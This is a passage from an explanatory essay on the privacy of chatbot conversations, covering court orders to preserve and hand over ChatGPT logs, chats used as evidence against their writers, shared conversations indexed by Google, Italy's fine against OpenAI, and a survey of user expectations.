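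Under the May order, OpenAI had to keep a chat that a user deleted in June 2025, even though it had promised to erase deleted chats after 30 days. The order also covered ordinary API traffic. If a company like the insurer had told its customers that the model provider deletes their messages within 30 days, the order would have made that statement false, even though the company had no part in the lawsuit. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. When the general duty to retain chats ended, OpenAI kept those it had already set aside.

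Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the 20 million conversations are a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 and include no business or API traffic. The sample period ended six months before the preservation order began, so the order can account for at most the few conversations that users tried to delete while it was in force. OpenAI had the rest because it keeps tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) notes.

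According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample for conversations involving the plaintiffs and hand over only those, but Wang refused. There is a good statistical reason to want the whole sample, since a random sample can show how often ChatGPT reproduces articles, while conversations selected for involving newspapers can show only that it sometimes does. With 20 million conversations, the publishers have a 95% chance of seeing anything that happens at least once in about 7 million conversations.

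The privacy argument also failed. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that Wang found the records relevant and noted that they were de-identified and protected by several other safeguards. Stein found her orders "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his view that she had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the documents.

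Removing names doesn't make long conversations anonymous, so users' privacy depends largely on the court's limits on who may read the sample and how they may use it. These limits may well work, since lawyers who break them risk serious penalties. But OpenAI's users didn't choose the limits and can't check that everyone follows them.

The March order went further. ChatGPT produced the 88 million logs before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop it from repeating protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Wang planned to explain her reasons later and put off deciding whether to sanction OpenAI.

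Deleting conversations sooner would have left less to hand over, but a company has to make this routine before a dispute begins. In the United States, it must stop deleting relevant records once it expects a lawsuit. Operators can't delete consumer chatbot conversations as freely as internal logs, because many users want their old conversations to stay available. Even if the insurer deleted its debugging copies after 30 days, the IVF question could still be in the customer's saved history when a court asks for it.

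### Chats as evidence about their writers

In other cases, unlike the copyright case, courts have looked at chats to learn about the person who wrote them. A Washington Post review from August 2026, summarised by TechSpot, counted 12 public court cases in two years that cited chatbot conversations. The count is probably too low, because investigators and lawyers collect a lot of evidence that stays out of public files.

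A teenager identified as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube in 2023, alleging that their platforms had contributed to social media addiction and mental health problems. The defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, which included a message from October 2024 in which he asked what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. R.K.C.'s lawyers settled with three of the companies and dropped the case against Meta, saying they were concerned about putting him through a long trial. Mike Morgan, a partner at the law firm Morgan & Morgan, said the messages did not affect the outcome.

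The case still shows how a chat can be used against its writer. R.K.C. asked a private question about his family, and the companies he was suing could read it and look for a financial motive. Conversations with a chatbot generally lack the legal protection of those with a lawyer, doctor or therapist.

An operator's retention policy has only limited influence on whether police can obtain a user's conversations. In many cases police find them by searching a phone, so they don't need the AI company's help. Their access then depends on whether the chat is still in the user's own history.

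Stored chats can also help the people who wrote them. If the insurer's assistant tells a customer that her plan covers a second round of IVF and she pays for treatment because of it, the transcript is her best proof. An insurer that deletes every transcript after 30 days protects her privacy but may also destroy that proof before the clinic's invoice arrives. Letting customers download their conversations would reduce this problem.

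### Shared conversations on Google

The best-documented exposure came from a sharing feature, not a server breach. In 2025 OpenAI let users make shared ChatGPT conversations discoverable by search engines. Users had to choose a chat to share and then tick a box. Fortune (2025) reported that over 4,500 conversations appeared in Google, some of them highly personal.

404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reports that a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that were searchable on Google. They included what appeared to be non-disclosure agreements, discussions of confidential contracts, and users' attempts to understand their relationships. OpenAI did not dispute the figure when 404 Media asked about it.

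OpenAI removed the feature and called it a short-lived experiment. The company correctly said in its defence that every user had opted in twice, but it also conceded that the feature gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident. Someone who shares a link with a colleague may tick a box without realising that strangers can then find the conversation with an ordinary search.

After the pages were removed from Google, an investigation collected by the AI Incident Database still found more than 100,000 shared chats in the Internet Archive, where anyone with the link could open them. In 2006, copies of AOL's search files also stayed online after the company removed them. A retention period has no effect on copies that other people have made.

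Fortune reported in August 2025 that shared conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, had also appeared in Google's search results. Two companies made the same design mistake within weeks, which suggests that operators should exclude shared pages from search engines by default. The safest course for the insurer is not to offer public links at all.

### The Italian fine

Regulators have rarely punished a chatbot company for how it handles conversations. The best-known attempt began in March 2023, when a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and Italy's data protection authority opened an investigation. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million. Constantin reports that €9 million of this was for processing personal data without an adequate legal basis, and that the authority also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign on Italian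 television and radio.

OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and challenged it in court, so the fine reflects one regulator's conclusion rather than a settled interpretation of the law. It is also little guide to retention periods, because much of the dispute was about using personal data to train models. An operator that stores prompts only to find faults would have to defend a different purpose.

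### What users believe

Courts and regulators judge disclosures partly by what a reasonable user would expect, and a survey experiment with 300 US ChatGPT users provides some evidence of those expectations. In it, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email or social media posts. Nearly half had still discussed their health with ChatGPT, and over a third had discussed their finances.

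The respondents also tended to doubt that their conversations would stay private. The strength of this doubt can be estimated from the reported test statistic, t = −6.9. Dividing it by the square root of the number of respondents gives

−6.9 ÷ √300 ≈ −0.4

The average answer was therefore about 0.4 standard deviations on the doubtful side of the comparison value. If that value was the neutral midpoint of the scale and the answers followed a bell curve, about a third of the respondents still leaned towards expecting privacy.

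These results only partly support the claim that users have no idea what happens to their chats, because many vaguely suspect that someone could see them. But the figures don't measure how many know that a contractor may read the whole conversation next to a summary of earlier ones. Using ChatGPT for health questions doesn't prove that people accept the risk, since they may have no one else to ask or may not think about privacy while they type.

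### From cases to rates

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a harm is possible, and it often shows which decision led to the harm. The search engine episode showed that a tick box does not reliably prevent accidental publication. Since the May 2025 order, operators cannot promise without qualification that their provider will delete everything within 30 days.

The public cases do not show how often such things happen, because they are not a random sample. Project Lily came to light only because someone leaked documents. If a contractor recognised a neighbour in a conversation and told a friend, probably nobody else would ever find out. Successes are reported just as selectively, since a police affidavit describes the threat that proved real and leaves out the false alarms.

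These figures also can't be turned into rates. The 12 court cases don't give a risk per user, because nobody knows how many lawyers and police officers obtained chats that never appeared in a public file. The 100,000 indexed conversations came from people who had used a particular sharing feature, and OpenAI hasn't published how many people used it.

Operators could supply some of the missing figures. Anthropic already publishes how many accounts it bans, how many bans are appealed and how many are reversed. Operators could also publish how many conversations their staff and contractors opened and for which purposes, how many of those contained personal details that the filter had missed, and how many reports to the police were mistaken. OpenAI states that it logs all access to user content, so it should already be able to count the conversations opened.
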